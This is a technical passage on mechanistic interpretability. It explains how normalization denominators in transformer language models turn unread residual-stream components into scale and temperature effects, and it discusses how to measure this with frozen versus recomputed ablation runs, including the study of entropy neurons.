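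If the stream already has a component along $k$, the effect is first-order: $c \approx 1 - r\cos\theta$. When $\cos\theta = 0.5$, adding a vector a tenth as long as the stream gives $c = 0.949$, a change about ten times as large as in the perpendicular case, and subtracting it gives $c = 1.048$. A randomly chosen direction is close to perpendicular to the stream. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with the stream is typically about 1/64, so the squared term dominates once the added vector is longer than about 3% of the stream.

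Analysts often remove a component altogether, and then they need only one property of the stream. Let $u$ be the part of $Px$ that lies in the common kernel. The kernel share is

$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{\lVert Px\rVert^2}.$$

Removing $u$ leaves a fraction $1-\kappa$ of the squared length, so $c = 1/\sqrt{1-\kappa}$. Adding a kernel component to a stream that had none gives $c = \sqrt{1-\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the component's share of the squared length after the addition.

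| Kernel share | $c$ when the component is removed | Change in readouts | $c$ when the component is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | +1% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1.05 | +5% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1.41 | +41% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 3.16 | +216% | 0.32 |

In the three-dimensional example, the stream $(2, 1, 2)$ has a kernel share of 4/9, so $c = 1.34$, which matches the growth of about a third found there.

The table shows that removing a small share of the stream's squared length has little effect on the readouts. If a stream of 768 dimensions spread its squared length evenly, a kernel of twelve dimensions would hold 1.6% of it, and removing that component would raise the readouts by 0.8%. The scale effect is large only if much of the stream's length lies in the kernel, as can happen when massive activations are there.

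Replacing the kernel component is as easy to calculate as removing it. If $u'$ takes the place of $u$, and $\kappa'$ is the squared length of $u'$ divided by that of the original centred stream, then

$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \kappa + \kappa'}}.$$

Doubling a component with a 10% share makes $\kappa'$ equal to 0.4 and gives $c = 0.88$. Replacing a component with its average over many inputs has no effect at a token where it already equals that average. This replacement can therefore have almost no effect for a component that has a large norm but is nearly constant, even though deleting the component changes the scale a great deal.

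Blocks in pre-norm models respond far more to the stream's direction than to its length, but enlarging one coordinate changes both. If an unread coordinate grows from 50% of the squared length to 90%, the next block's matrices receive less than half as much of everything else ($c = \sqrt{0.1/0.5} = 0.45$). *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) makes a common mistake when it argues from the blocks' sensitivity to direction that a coordinate can become very large without much effect on the next block.

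### Changes that leave the scale alone

Under LayerNorm, the all-ones vector has $Pk = 0$, so adding any amount of it gives $c = 1$ at this layer and every later one. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) notes that the kernel of $P$ is the line through this vector, so no other direction has this property.

The other exact exception is a change within the kernel that preserves the kernel component's length, so that $\kappa' = \kappa$, such as reversing the component's sign or rotating it within the kernel. At the final normalization, such a change does not affect the output, because the numerator and denominator stay the same and no further layer follows.

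Earlier in the network, the same change leaves readouts unaffected only until a later block writes into the kernel. In the earlier example stream $(2, 1, 2)$, reversing the sign of the third coordinate, which no matrix reads, keeps the length at 3, so the next block receives the same input and writes the same output. If that output is $(0, 0, 1)$, the original stream becomes $(2, 1, 3)$, with squared length 14, and the altered one becomes $(2, 1, -1)$, with squared length 6. At the following normalization, every readout in the altered run is $\sqrt{14/6} \approx 1.53$ times its original value.

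If a block writes $w$ after $u'$ has replaced $u$, the squared lengths of the two centred streams differ by $2(u'-u)\cdot w$. The two runs stay identical only if everything written by later blocks, including the last, is perpendicular to $u' - u$. An analyst cannot establish this from the read-in matrices, because it depends on what the output matrices write.

Rescaling the whole stream is also harmless at the final normalization, but not before it. Suppose the stream is $\alpha x$ instead of $x$. The next sublayer receives the same normalized input and writes the same output $f$, so the stream becomes $\alpha x + f$, which has the same direction as $x + f/\alpha$. Stretching the stream ($\alpha > 1$) therefore weakens the sublayer's contribution relative to everything before it.

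Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, measured the effect of such changes in Pythia-410M. They lengthened or shortened the stream at every token in layers 8 to 15 and compared the result with rotations that moved the stream equally far. The stream's typical length there was 15 to 25. Moving the stream a distance of 1 raised the loss by 0.009 nats when only its length changed and by 0.368 nats when it was rotated. At a distance of 5, the increases were 0.70 nats for length changes and 3.76 nats for rotations. Length changes therefore harmed this model much less than rotations of the same size, though they still raised the loss.

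Vardhan and Teja then ran the model with these length changes but gave the sublayers in layers 8 to 15 their original LayerNorm outputs. This recovered 29.9% of the lost performance. They attribute the rest to MLPs and residual connections. But with their original inputs restored, the MLPs in those layers would have computed their original outputs, so the remaining loss must come from the rescaled stream, which later layers read with its parts in the wrong proportions. The comparison between length and rotation does not hold for every model. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, small length changes did about five times as much damage as rotations.

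### The final normalization: a change of temperature

At the final normalization, as *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes out for RMSNorm, every contribution to the logits has the same scale. Changing that scale multiplies all the logits by $c$. If $z$ denotes the original logits,

$$z' = cz = \frac{z}{T}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{c}.$$

This is equivalent to setting the sampling temperature $T$ of a language model. A $c$ below 1 raises the temperature and makes the prediction less certain, and a $c$ above 1 does the opposite.

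The ranking of the tokens stays the same unless LayerNorm's constant $\beta = Wb$, which $c$ does not multiply, alters it. With that constant, the gap between tokens $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$z_i' - z_j' = c\,(z_i - z_j) + (1-c)(\beta_i - \beta_j).$$

If token $i$ leads by 0.1 but has a constant lower by 0.5, then at $c = 0.707$ it falls behind by 0.08. Only tokens with close scores or very different constants can swap ranks. This cannot happen in models without biases. The first *OLMo* (2024) models, for instance, follow LLaMA and PaLM in omitting all bias terms, so the scale change preserves the ranking exactly even though they use LayerNorm.

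If three tokens have logits 4, 2 and 0, adding an unread vector perpendicular to the residual stream and of the same length gives a scale ratio of 0.707. The logits become 2.83, 1.41 and 0, and the top token's probability falls from 0.867 to 0.768.

| Original logit | Probability before | Probability after | Loss if this token is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.867 | 0.768 | 0.14 → 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.187 | 2.14 → 1.68 |
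| 0 | 0.016 | 0.045 | 4.14 → 3.09 |

How far does the whole distribution move? Let $F(t) = \log\sum_i e^{t z_i}$, so that $F'(1)$ is the average logit under the original probabilities $p$ and $F''(1)$ is the variance of the logits under $p$. The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is

$$K = (1-c)\,F'(1) + F(c) - F(1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z).$$

The first-order terms cancel, leaving only the squared term. In the example, the variance is 0.634, and the approximation gives 0.027 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.034. The approximation is more accurate for smaller changes. A modest change of scale hardly affects a nearly certain prediction, because its variance is close to zero.

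The table shows that the loss can rise or fall. Its derivative with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ is the average logit under $p$ minus the logit of the correct token. The average here is 3.70. If the top token is correct, its logit of 4 is above the average, so lowering $c$ raises the loss. If another token is correct, lowering $c$ reduces the loss, sometimes by a lot. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* reports the same pattern for an entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, which slightly raises the loss on correct predictions and greatly reduces it on confident mistakes.

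Over many tokens, these gains and losses can cancel. If the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies, the average loss would rise by $K$, so any change of scale would do some harm. But a model that is too confident on some kinds of text could improve there when $c$ falls. Individual predictions can therefore change even when the average loss stays close to the original, so it makes sense to report $K$ or the change in each token's loss as well.

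### Earlier normalization layers: attention

An attention head compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of the tokens it can attend to. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head uses them to compute a weighted sum of those tokens' value vectors. All three vectors come from the normalized stream, so a change of scale at a token affects its query, key and value.

Let $c_i$ be the scale ratio at token $i$, $S_{ij}$ the score between the query at token $i$ and the key at token $j$, and $v_j$ the value at token $j$. Biases aside,

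$$S_{ij}' = c_i\,c_j\,S_{ij}, \qquad v_j' = c_j\,v_j.$$

Rotary position embeddings, which many current models use, only rotate queries and keys, so the factors pass through them unchanged.

Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, interpret the two factors in the score by their effects on attention. A longer query multiplies a whole row of scores and sharpens that token's attention, like a lower temperature. A longer key multiplies a column, which changes how strongly the key's token counts for every token that attends to it.

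Suppose a query gives two earlier tokens scores of 3 and 1. The table shows the effect of a scale ratio of 0.707 at different tokens. The last column is the size of the first token's contribution, which is its attention weight times the factor on its value.

| Where the scale changes | Scores | Weight on the first token | Its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3, 1 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| At the querying token | 2.12, 0.71 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
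| At the first earlier token | 2.12, 1 | 0.754 | 0.533 |
| At all three | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.517 |

A 29% scale change at a single token cuts its contribution by 39%, because both its key and its value shrink. If the score had been negative, the shorter key would have raised the token's attention weight by moving the score up towards zero.

Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, identified this interference in general. Their example is a head that should attend by position alone. Write the stream as the sum of parts for a token's position, its type and the type of the token before it. Even if the head's matrices read only the position part, pre-norm gives them

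$$\frac{x_{\text{pos}}}{\lVert x_{\text{pos}} + x_{\text{type}} + x_{\text{prev-type}}\rVert},$$

up to a constant. The other two parts still affect how strongly the position part counts. Menary and colleagues prove that heads can keep such parts fully separate only if each part has a constant length and all the parts are perpendicular to one another.

If an unread component and the rest of the stream each have the same length at every token, the component only divides the readouts by a constant and carries no information about the input. Removing it would still change the output, because the trained weights depend on that constant. If the component's length varies between tokens, it also passes a signal to matrices that do not read it.

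A head that gives almost all its attention to one token is fairly resistant to a small change of scale. Rescaling the query cannot change which score is highest, and rescaling a key by a factor close to 1 usually does not either. But with scores of 10 and 9.2, a scale ratio of 0.9 at the leading token reduces its score to 9, so the other token now has the highest score. Menary and colleagues call such a switch circuit collapse. The attended token's value still scales in proportion to $c_j$, even when the attention weights do not change.

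Menary and colleagues tested how sensitive a small transformer trained on addition was to these factors. When they multiplied the lengths of its queries, keys and value outputs by random noise of 1% in every layer, accuracy fell by roughly 10% or more. Heads that concentrated their attention on one token were stable at that level. The noise had to reach 11% before 1% of those attention patterns collapsed, or 7.5% and 5.5% in two variants of the model.

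These figures are hard to carry over to a language model. The noise was independent for each vector, whereas a real scale change multiplies a token's query, key and value by the same factor. Menary and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment did not show how much interference occurs naturally. They did find that, in ordinary use, 90% of the attended vectors had lengths within 20% of the median.

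In a standard 190-million-parameter language model, Tao and colleagues swapped the lengths of keys among tokens at the same position in different texts, while keeping each key's direction. The loss rose by 0.188 nats. This figure does not isolate the effect of the scale, because a key's length depends on the numerator as well as the denominator. But the increase does show that the model uses differences in key length, which a scale change at some tokens would disturb.

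### Earlier normalization layers: MLPs

An MLP's response to $c$ depends on its nonlinearity. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* writes the standard MLP as $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + \beta_{\text{in}}) + \beta_{\text{out}}$, where $x$ is the normalized stream and $\sigma$ is usually GELU, a smooth function that suppresses negative inputs. The scale ratio multiplies $W_{\text{in}}x$ but not the bias. If a neuron's weighted sum is 3 and its bias is −2.5, the input to GELU is 0.5 and the output is about 0.35. With $c = 0.707$, the weighted sum falls to 2.12, the input to −0.38 and the output to about −0.13, so the scale change switches the neuron from active to slightly negative.

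The Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 configurations in *ArchSpace* use a gated MLP called SwiGLU. It computes two numbers for each neuron, a gate $g$ and an "up" value, and multiplies the up value by $g/(1+e^{-g})$. The scale ratio $c$ multiplies both the gate and the up value. With $c = 0.707$, the output of a neuron whose gate is 2 falls to 46% of its original value, while the output of one whose gate is −2 falls to 82%. Because the neurons change by different factors, the MLP's output changes direction as well as length.

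In a mixture-of-experts model, $c$ also multiplies the router's scores. A router without a bias still selects the same experts, but if a softmax sets their weights, a $c$ below 1 makes those weights more even.

### How the change leaves the kernel

The change to the stream lies in the common kernel, but the change it causes in a block's output usually does not. The simplest case is an attention sublayer whose attention weights stay the same. If every token has the same scale ratio, the values are all multiplied by $c$, and the sublayer writes $cf$ instead of $f$ (again without biases). A later folded matrix $B$ maps the difference, $(c-1)f$, to $(c-1)Bf$. When $c \neq 1$, this is zero only if $Bf = 0$. If that held for every later matrix, the sublayer would be of little use to the model.

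In the three-dimensional example, suppose that the next sublayer adds the readout of $A_1 = (1, -1, 0)$ to the first coordinate, and that $A_2 = (1, 1, 0)$ then reads the stream.

| | Original stream | Third coordinate removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | $(2, 1, 2)$ | $(2, 1, 0)$ |
| Readout of $A_1$ | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Stream after the sublayer | $(2.58, 1, 2)$ | $(2.77, 1, 0)$ |
| $A_2$ times the stream | 3.58 | 3.77 |
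| Readout of $A_2$ | 1.82 | 2.22 |

Before the sublayer, removing the third coordinate left the product of $A_2$ with the stream at 3. After the sublayer, the products with and without that coordinate removed differ by 5.5%, although $A_2$ still has no weight on it. The new denominator raises the readout by a further 16%, for a total of 22%.

After the first affected sublayer, the two runs differ by $ak$ plus a difference that later matrices read directly. Both affect every later sublayer, so the final logits need not be a rescaled copy of the original ones, and the most probable token can change. The ratio of the final denominators describes only part of this change, so finding the whole effect of a change in the middle of a model requires running the rest of the model.

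Even if $k$ is perpendicular to the stream at the point where it is added, later sublayers may write along $k$. The stream is then no longer perpendicular to $k$ at the next normalization, so the first-order effect there, which the gradient measures, need not be zero.

### Models that normalize in other places

Many recent models also normalize the queries and keys, which removes part of the scale effect. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the model divides each head's query by the root mean square of its coordinates, multiplies by a learned gain, and does the same to the keys. Multiplying a query by $c$ also multiplies its root mean square by $c$, so the two factors cancel. The cancellation is exact if $\epsilon$ is zero and the query and key projections have no biases. Tao and colleagues prove that, with a positive $\epsilon$, the remaining dependence on length falls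 off rapidly as the vector gets longer.

Qwen 3 is a current example. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) reports that it normalizes each head's queries and keys separately, as Gemma 3 does, while Olmo 2 and 3 normalize all the heads of a layer together. The factor $c$ cancels in both designs because it is the same for every head at a token. When Tao and colleagues repeated the key-length exchange in a model with query-key normalization, the loss rose by 0.00012 nats rather than 0.188.

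But query-key normalization does not normalize the values. In the earlier example with two attended tokens, a scale ratio of 0.707 at the first token would leave its attention weight at 0.881 but reduce its contribution to 0.623. $c$ also affects the MLPs and the final normalization as before. In Qwen 3, an unread direction therefore cannot change the attention pattern in the next attention sublayer, but it can change that sublayer's output, which can in turn change attention patterns in later layers.

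Menary and colleagues also tested a variant that normalizes queries, keys and values after their projections, so that $c$ cancels throughout the attention sublayer. It performed about as well as pre-norm on addition problems like those in its training data (91.0% against 91.4%) but generalized worse to harder ones (46.8% against 66.7%).

Moving the normalization to the output of each block has a larger effect. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the OLMo 2 attention update as

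$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attn}(x)),$$

and the MLP update has the same form. The attention and MLP matrices take in the stream without normalization. If they all map $k$ to zero, every block computes exactly what it would have computed without $k$, because no denominator on the input side includes $k$. The kernel argument is valid inside the blocks. Bertsch and colleagues report that Olmo 3 keeps this arrangement.

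Such a model has no gain or mean subtraction in front of the blocks' matrices, so the relevant kernels are those of the raw weights. It still has a final normalization before the unembedding. For an exact common-kernel direction $k$ in Olmo 3, adding $ak$ doesn't change any block's output, so $ak$ is the only difference in the stream when it reaches that normalization. The entire effect on the token's prediction is then a change in softmax temperature, given by the scale ratio at that layer.

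*Peri-LN* (2025) studies models that normalize both the input and the output of each block. The input normalization works as in ordinary pre-norm, so $c$ still reaches the block's matrices. The output normalization then cancels any factor common to the whole output. For example, it removes the $c$ if an attention sublayer writes $cf$ instead of $f$. It would not undo the change if values from different tokens had different factors, or if an MLP's neurons responded unequally.

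### How growth with depth reduces a fixed vector's share

The residual stream usually gets longer as it passes through a pre-norm model, which *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls a well-known phenomenon. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, explain this growth with the same geometry that determines the scale ratio. When a sublayer adds $w$ to the stream $x$, the squared length changes by $2x\cdot w + \lVert w\rVert^2$. The stream therefore gets longer when the output is perpendicular to it, even longer when the output points the same way, and shorter only when the output points sufficiently against it.

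In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer over most of the network. To produce this growth with a single output, a layer would have to write a vector 30% as long as the stream if the output were perpendicular to the stream, but only 4.5% as long if it were parallel.

If an early layer writes an unread vector and no later layer adds to or cancels it, the vector's length stays fixed while the stream's squared length grows by about 9.2% a layer. The vector's share of the squared length therefore halves roughly every eight layers. Between layers 5 and 41, the stream becomes about 4.9 times as long, and the vector's share falls by a factor of about 24.

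| Share at layer 5 | $c$ if removed there | Share at layer 41 | $c$ if removed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.4% | 1.002 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 2.1% | 1.01 |

A fixed vector can have a large effect on the scale early in the model and almost none near the end. How fast the stream grows varies between models and tokens. The first token's stream in GPT-2 XL grows much faster at the start, and in some Pythia models the stream gets shorter in the last two layers. *LayerRoPE* also describes methods that slow the growth, such as multiplying each normalized input by a factor that falls with depth. That factor is the same with or without $k$, so the formula for $c$ doesn't change. But when the stream grows more slowly, a fixed vector remains a larger share of it for longer.

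The total kernel share can stay the same or rise even when the share of any one vector falls, because later layers can write new components into the kernel and the common kernel can gain dimensions with depth. A share measured at one layer therefore applies only to that layer.

Removing a vector at an early layer can affect the model's output even if the vector's share is small by the end. Removing a vector with a 50% share at layer 5 raises the readouts there by 41%, so the next sublayers write different outputs. Those differences remain in the stream after the vector's share has shrunk to 2%, and the unembedding can read them.

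## Measuring the effect through the scale separately from the direct effect

The scale ratio describes one normalization layer at one token. An analyst can run the model three times on the same input to measure how a change affects its predictions on real text and how much of that effect comes from the denominators.

1. Unchanged run: run the model as it is, and store the logits and the denominator $s$ of every normalization layer at every token.
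2. Recomputed run: make the change, and let each normalization layer compute its denominator from the changed stream, as it would in ordinary use.
3. Frozen run: make the same change, but divide by the denominators stored in the unchanged run.

Subtracting the unchanged run from the recomputed run gives the real effect, which includes the change in scale. Subtracting the unchanged run from the frozen run gives the effect with the scale held fixed. The difference between the recomputed and frozen runs comes from the normalization denominators.

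For a change $\delta$ to the stream just before the final normalization, the three sets of logits are

$$z = \frac{Ax}{s(x)} + \beta, \qquad z_F = \frac{A(x+\delta)}{s(x)} + \beta, \qquad z_R = \frac{A(x+\delta)}{s(x+\delta)} + \beta,$$

where $z_F$ comes from the frozen run, $z_R$ from the recomputed run, and $\beta$ is the constant that LayerNorm's bias adds. Biases aside, $z_R$ is $z_F$ times the scale ratio $c$, so at this layer an analyst can get the frozen logits from the recomputed ones without running the model again.

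Two checks catch most coding errors. With $\delta = 0$, all three runs must give the same logits. If $\delta$ lies exactly in the common kernel and the frozen run fixes every later denominator, the frozen and unchanged runs must agree up to rounding. If they don't, some later matrix reads $\delta$.

Under LayerNorm, the frozen run should keep the old denominator but subtract the new mean, because mean subtraction is part of the folded matrix $A$. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* sets up its frozen run this way. If the analyst also kept the old mean, adding the all-ones vector would change the frozen logits, even though it doesn't change the real model's logits.

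### What to put in the component's place

An analyst who ablates a component has to replace it with something, and the choice of replacement affects the scale. Take a neuron whose output vector has length 5 and is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, which has length 10. Suppose the neuron's activation is 0 at half of the tokens and 2 at the other half. The stream's squared length is then 100 at the first half and 200 at the second, with an average of 150.

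| Replacement for the activation | $c$ where the activation was 0 | $c$ where it was 2 | Average squared length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1.41 | 100 |
| The average, 1 | 0.89 | 1.26 | 125 |
| The activation at a random token | 1 or 0.71 | 1.41 or 1 | 150 |

Replacing the neuron's activation with zero removes its whole contribution, including a constant part that the trained weights may depend on. Replacing the activation with its average removes only the variation, but also shortens the stream on average, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The model may then become more confident overall, even if the variation carried no useful information.

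Resampling, the last row of the table, avoids this shift but is noisier, so it takes several draws per token. Another option, clipping, lowers the activation to its average only where it is above average, which isolates the effect of unusually high activations.

### Which denominators to freeze

Neurons in the last MLP are the easiest to test, since only the final normalization follows them. For a change earlier in the model, the analyst has to freeze the denominator of every later normalization layer, at every token that the change can reach through attention. If only the final denominator is frozen, the earlier ones can still alter the inputs to attention and the MLPs, and the measured direct effect will include those changes. Comparing the fully frozen run with a fourth run that freezes only the final denominator shows how much the earlier denominators contribute.

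Some models also normalize queries and keys, or the outputs of their sublayers. The denominators in these normalizations don't divide the residual stream, so the frozen run should still recompute them.

One can also replace each LayerNorm with its tangent, the linear function that matches it for very small changes around the unchanged stream. The tangent keeps only the first-order scale effect. Like a gradient, it therefore misses the effect of a perpendicular unread vector at that layer, however long the vector is.

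*Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) used tangents in a cell-biology model to find out why deleting components gave different results from a gradient-based score called conductance. Replacing every LayerNorm with its tangent reduced the normalized squared discrepancy only from 0.704 to 0.691. According to the paper, removing one nonlinear contribution can also remove a cancellation, so the two methods may not agree better afterwards. Similarly, a small difference between the recomputed and unchanged runs doesn't prove that the scale had little effect, because a direct effect may have offset it.

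### Which output to compare

Changes in loss are easy to interpret. At each token, the signed change with the denominators frozen plus the change due to the denominators exactly equals the change with the denominators recomputed. Averaging absolute changes over many tokens keeps gains and losses from cancelling, but the averages no longer add exactly. The KL divergence from the original prediction is never negative, so it can't cancel, and it can be computed without knowing the correct token. However, it isn't additive either.

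Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. If logits $z$ (without biases) change only by a factor $c$, the entropy $H$ satisfies

$$\frac{dH}{dc} = -c\,\mathrm{Var}(z),$$

where the variance is taken under the current probabilities. A smaller $c$ therefore always raises the entropy. This makes the sign of an entropy change informative about a pure scale change, but entropy can also change through the direct readout.

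A scale change at the final normalization barely affects the ranking of the tokens, so the share of positions at which the top prediction changes is the wrong measure of its effect. I would report the signed change in entropy or loss for both changed runs, along with the KL divergence, and use top-token changes mainly as a sign of direct readout.

### Two opposite meanings of "direct effect"

Published papers use "direct effect" for both the frozen and the recomputed effect. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, an effect is direct if it bypasses the change in the LayerNorm denominator. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, an effect is direct if it bypasses later attention heads and MLPs, even if it changes the final LayerNorm's denominator. For a neuron in the last MLP, the second definition therefore includes the effect through the denominator, which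 the first excludes.

| Effect on the output | *Confidence Regulation Neurons* | *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm* |
|---|---|---|
| At recomputed scale | Total effect | Direct effect |
| At frozen scale | Direct effect | Direct logit attribution |

The two papers correspond only in how they treat the denominator. *Confidence Regulation Neurons* replaces an activation with its average and measures the loss, while the other paper subtracts a component's whole output and measures logits. For components before the last MLP, the other paper's direct effect also leaves out all the responses of later layers, which a full recomputed run includes.

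*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* measured the difference between the two effects for GPT-2 Small's attention heads, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average difference in the correct token's logit was 49% of the average size of the effect at recomputed scale (95% confidence interval: 30 to 66%).

For a head that writes $h$ into a final stream $x$, the discrepancy is

$$A(x-h)\left(\frac{1}{s(x)} - \frac{1}{s(x-h)}\right).$$

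The discrepancy is proportional to the readout of everything except the head, so it can be large even for a head that contributes little to the token directly. The figure doesn't mean that frozen attribution gets the probabilities wrong by half, because a scale change also moves the logits of competing tokens, and the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

### How researchers found the entropy neurons

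Entropy neurons are an example of what the three runs can reveal. According to *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) first noticed neurons in GPT-2 with large output weights that barely interact with the unembedding. They suggested that these neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found them independently and named them entropy neurons, after observing that raising their activations changed the output's entropy more than raising other neurons' activations did. Neither group explained how the neurons change the entropy or what they do at their ordinary activations.

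*Confidence Regulation Neurons* started from two properties of a neuron's output vector $w$, which the neuron multiplies by its activation and adds to the stream. The first is the vector's length. The second is a measure taken over from Gurnee and colleagues,

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{w_t\cdot w}{\lVert w_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right),$$

where $w_t$ is the unembedding row of token $t$ and the variance runs over the vocabulary. It is low if the neuron pushes all logits by similar amounts, which the softmax mostly ignores, or if it hardly pushes any of them.

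In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a few neurons have long output vectors but very low logit variance. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so a long vector that did nothing should shrink. The paper concluded that these neurons must be useful in some way other than by directly changing the logits, and selected six for closer study.

All six write almost exclusively into the unembedding's near-kernel. To quantify this for any neuron, the paper computes

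$$q = \frac{\lVert V_0^\top w\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the directions in the effective kernel (the paper's own symbol is $\rho$). Because $q$ is a ratio of lengths, a value of 0.9 means that 81% of the squared length lies in the kernel. With a kernel of 12 dimensions out of 768, a random vector would have a $q$ of about 0.125.

### The ablation experiment

The weights suggest that these neurons act through the final scale, and the three runs test it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons* replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text from a dataset called C4. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the two effects are

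$$E_R = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(z_R) - \mathcal{L}(z)\bigr|, \qquad E_F = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\mathcal{L}(z_F) - \mathcal{L}(z)\bigr|.$$

For 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, the effect of ablation did not differ significantly between freezing the normalization scale and recomputing it. For the six entropy neurons the difference was substantial, and for some of these neurons the effect with the scale frozen was only a small fraction of the effect with it recomputed. Every ablation changes the denominator a little, but the random neurons show that for an ordinary neuron this change usually has little effect compared with the direct readout.

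The paper then summarized each last-layer neuron by the ratio

$$m = 1 - \frac{E_F}{E_R},$$

which it describes as the fraction of the neuron's effect that the final LayerNorm mediates. In GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the highest $q$ also had the highest $m$. This links a property of the weights to a measured effect, and it is the best evidence that writing into the effective kernel is what makes these neurons act through the scale.

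The ratio is a good way to find such neurons, but it isn't a true fraction. In the table, the correct token leads a single rival by 2, the scale ratio is 0.85 in every case, and only the direct readout differs.

| Lead at frozen scale | Lead at recomputed scale | Loss change at frozen scale | Added by the denominator | Total loss change | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.70 | 0 | +0.041 | +0.041 | 1 |
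| 1.8 | 1.53 | +0.026 | +0.043 | +0.069 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | 2.13 | −0.048 | +0.034 | −0.014 | −2.4 |

The denominator adds a similar amount to the loss in all three cases, yet $m$ ranges from 1 to −2.4. $m$ becomes negative when the direct readout and the scale change the loss in opposite directions. Such cases occur in practice. In the paper, a similar ratio for effects along a different pathway was clearly negative for some neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B.

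The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a neuron that barely affects the model can have an $m$ close to 1. The paper uses the ratio instead of the size of the scale effect alone because the aim was to find neurons with little direct effect, and a neuron with a long output vector that strongly promotes one token also changes the normalization denominator a lot. An analyst who wants to know whether a kernel direction can be ignored needs the size as well, and should report $E_R$ and $E_F$ rather than only their ratio.

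### Other model families

*Confidence Regulation Neurons* found neurons of the same kind in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B. In Llama-2 7B, ablating them changed the entropy but rarely the top token, as expected from a scale effect under RMSNorm. The samples for Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2B were small, at 30 sequences of 256 tokens.

Measured by the ratio $m$, the scale accounts for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. The paper suggests that the difference comes from architecture and training settings. The spectrum of the unembedding may also contribute, since Xu found no sharp drop in the spectrum for the Pythia models. Without a real near-kernel to write into, a neuron must affect the logits directly to some extent.

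Changes in entropy alone don't identify an entropy neuron. The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. They also change the model's confidence, but by moving the prediction towards or away from general token frequencies, not through the denominator. The paper measures this by holding the part of the logits along the frequency pattern fixed while everything else changes. As with the scale, the effect through the suspected pathway is measured by how much of the total effect disappears when that pathway is fixed.

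### Confidence on repeated text

Language models become very confident when a passage repeats, because they can predict the next token by copying from the first occurrence. Attention heads called induction heads do this by attending to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* used this setting to study entropy neurons, feeding GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens of web text twice in a row.

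Loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. To measure the effect of these changes, the paper clipped each neuron's activation in the second copy to its average in the first. Clipping the most influential neuron, 11.2378 (number 2,378 in layer 11), lowered the entropy by up to 70%. The neuron therefore normally makes the model much less certain about the repeated text, which limits the loss from a confident wrong prediction if the passage stops repeating.

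Clipping two of the other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy instead, so those neurons make the model a little more confident. Another neuron, 11.2870, is strongly active only for the first few tokens of a repetition, when a copied prediction is least certain to be right. On natural text with repeated six-token phrases, clipping 11.2378 still lowered the entropy, but by at most 20%.

Induction heads help activate these neurons. Forcing the most important of these heads to attend only to the first token lowered the activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average during repetition lowered the activation only to about 8. The neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that text is repeating, rather than to the token the head copies. For five of the six neurons, this signal appears to pass through later heads and MLPs before reaching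 the neuron.

The induction experiments had no frozen run, so the claim that the entropy changes come from the denominator is inferred from the earlier loss experiment, which used ordinary text. The inference is reasonable for 11.2378, but a frozen run on the repeated text would settle the question.

### Is confidence set only at the end?

Later work has looked at whether entropy neurons explain a model's calibration, meaning how well the probabilities it assigns to tokens match its accuracy. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes the confidence in these token probabilities from the confidence a model expresses in words, which may have a different origin.

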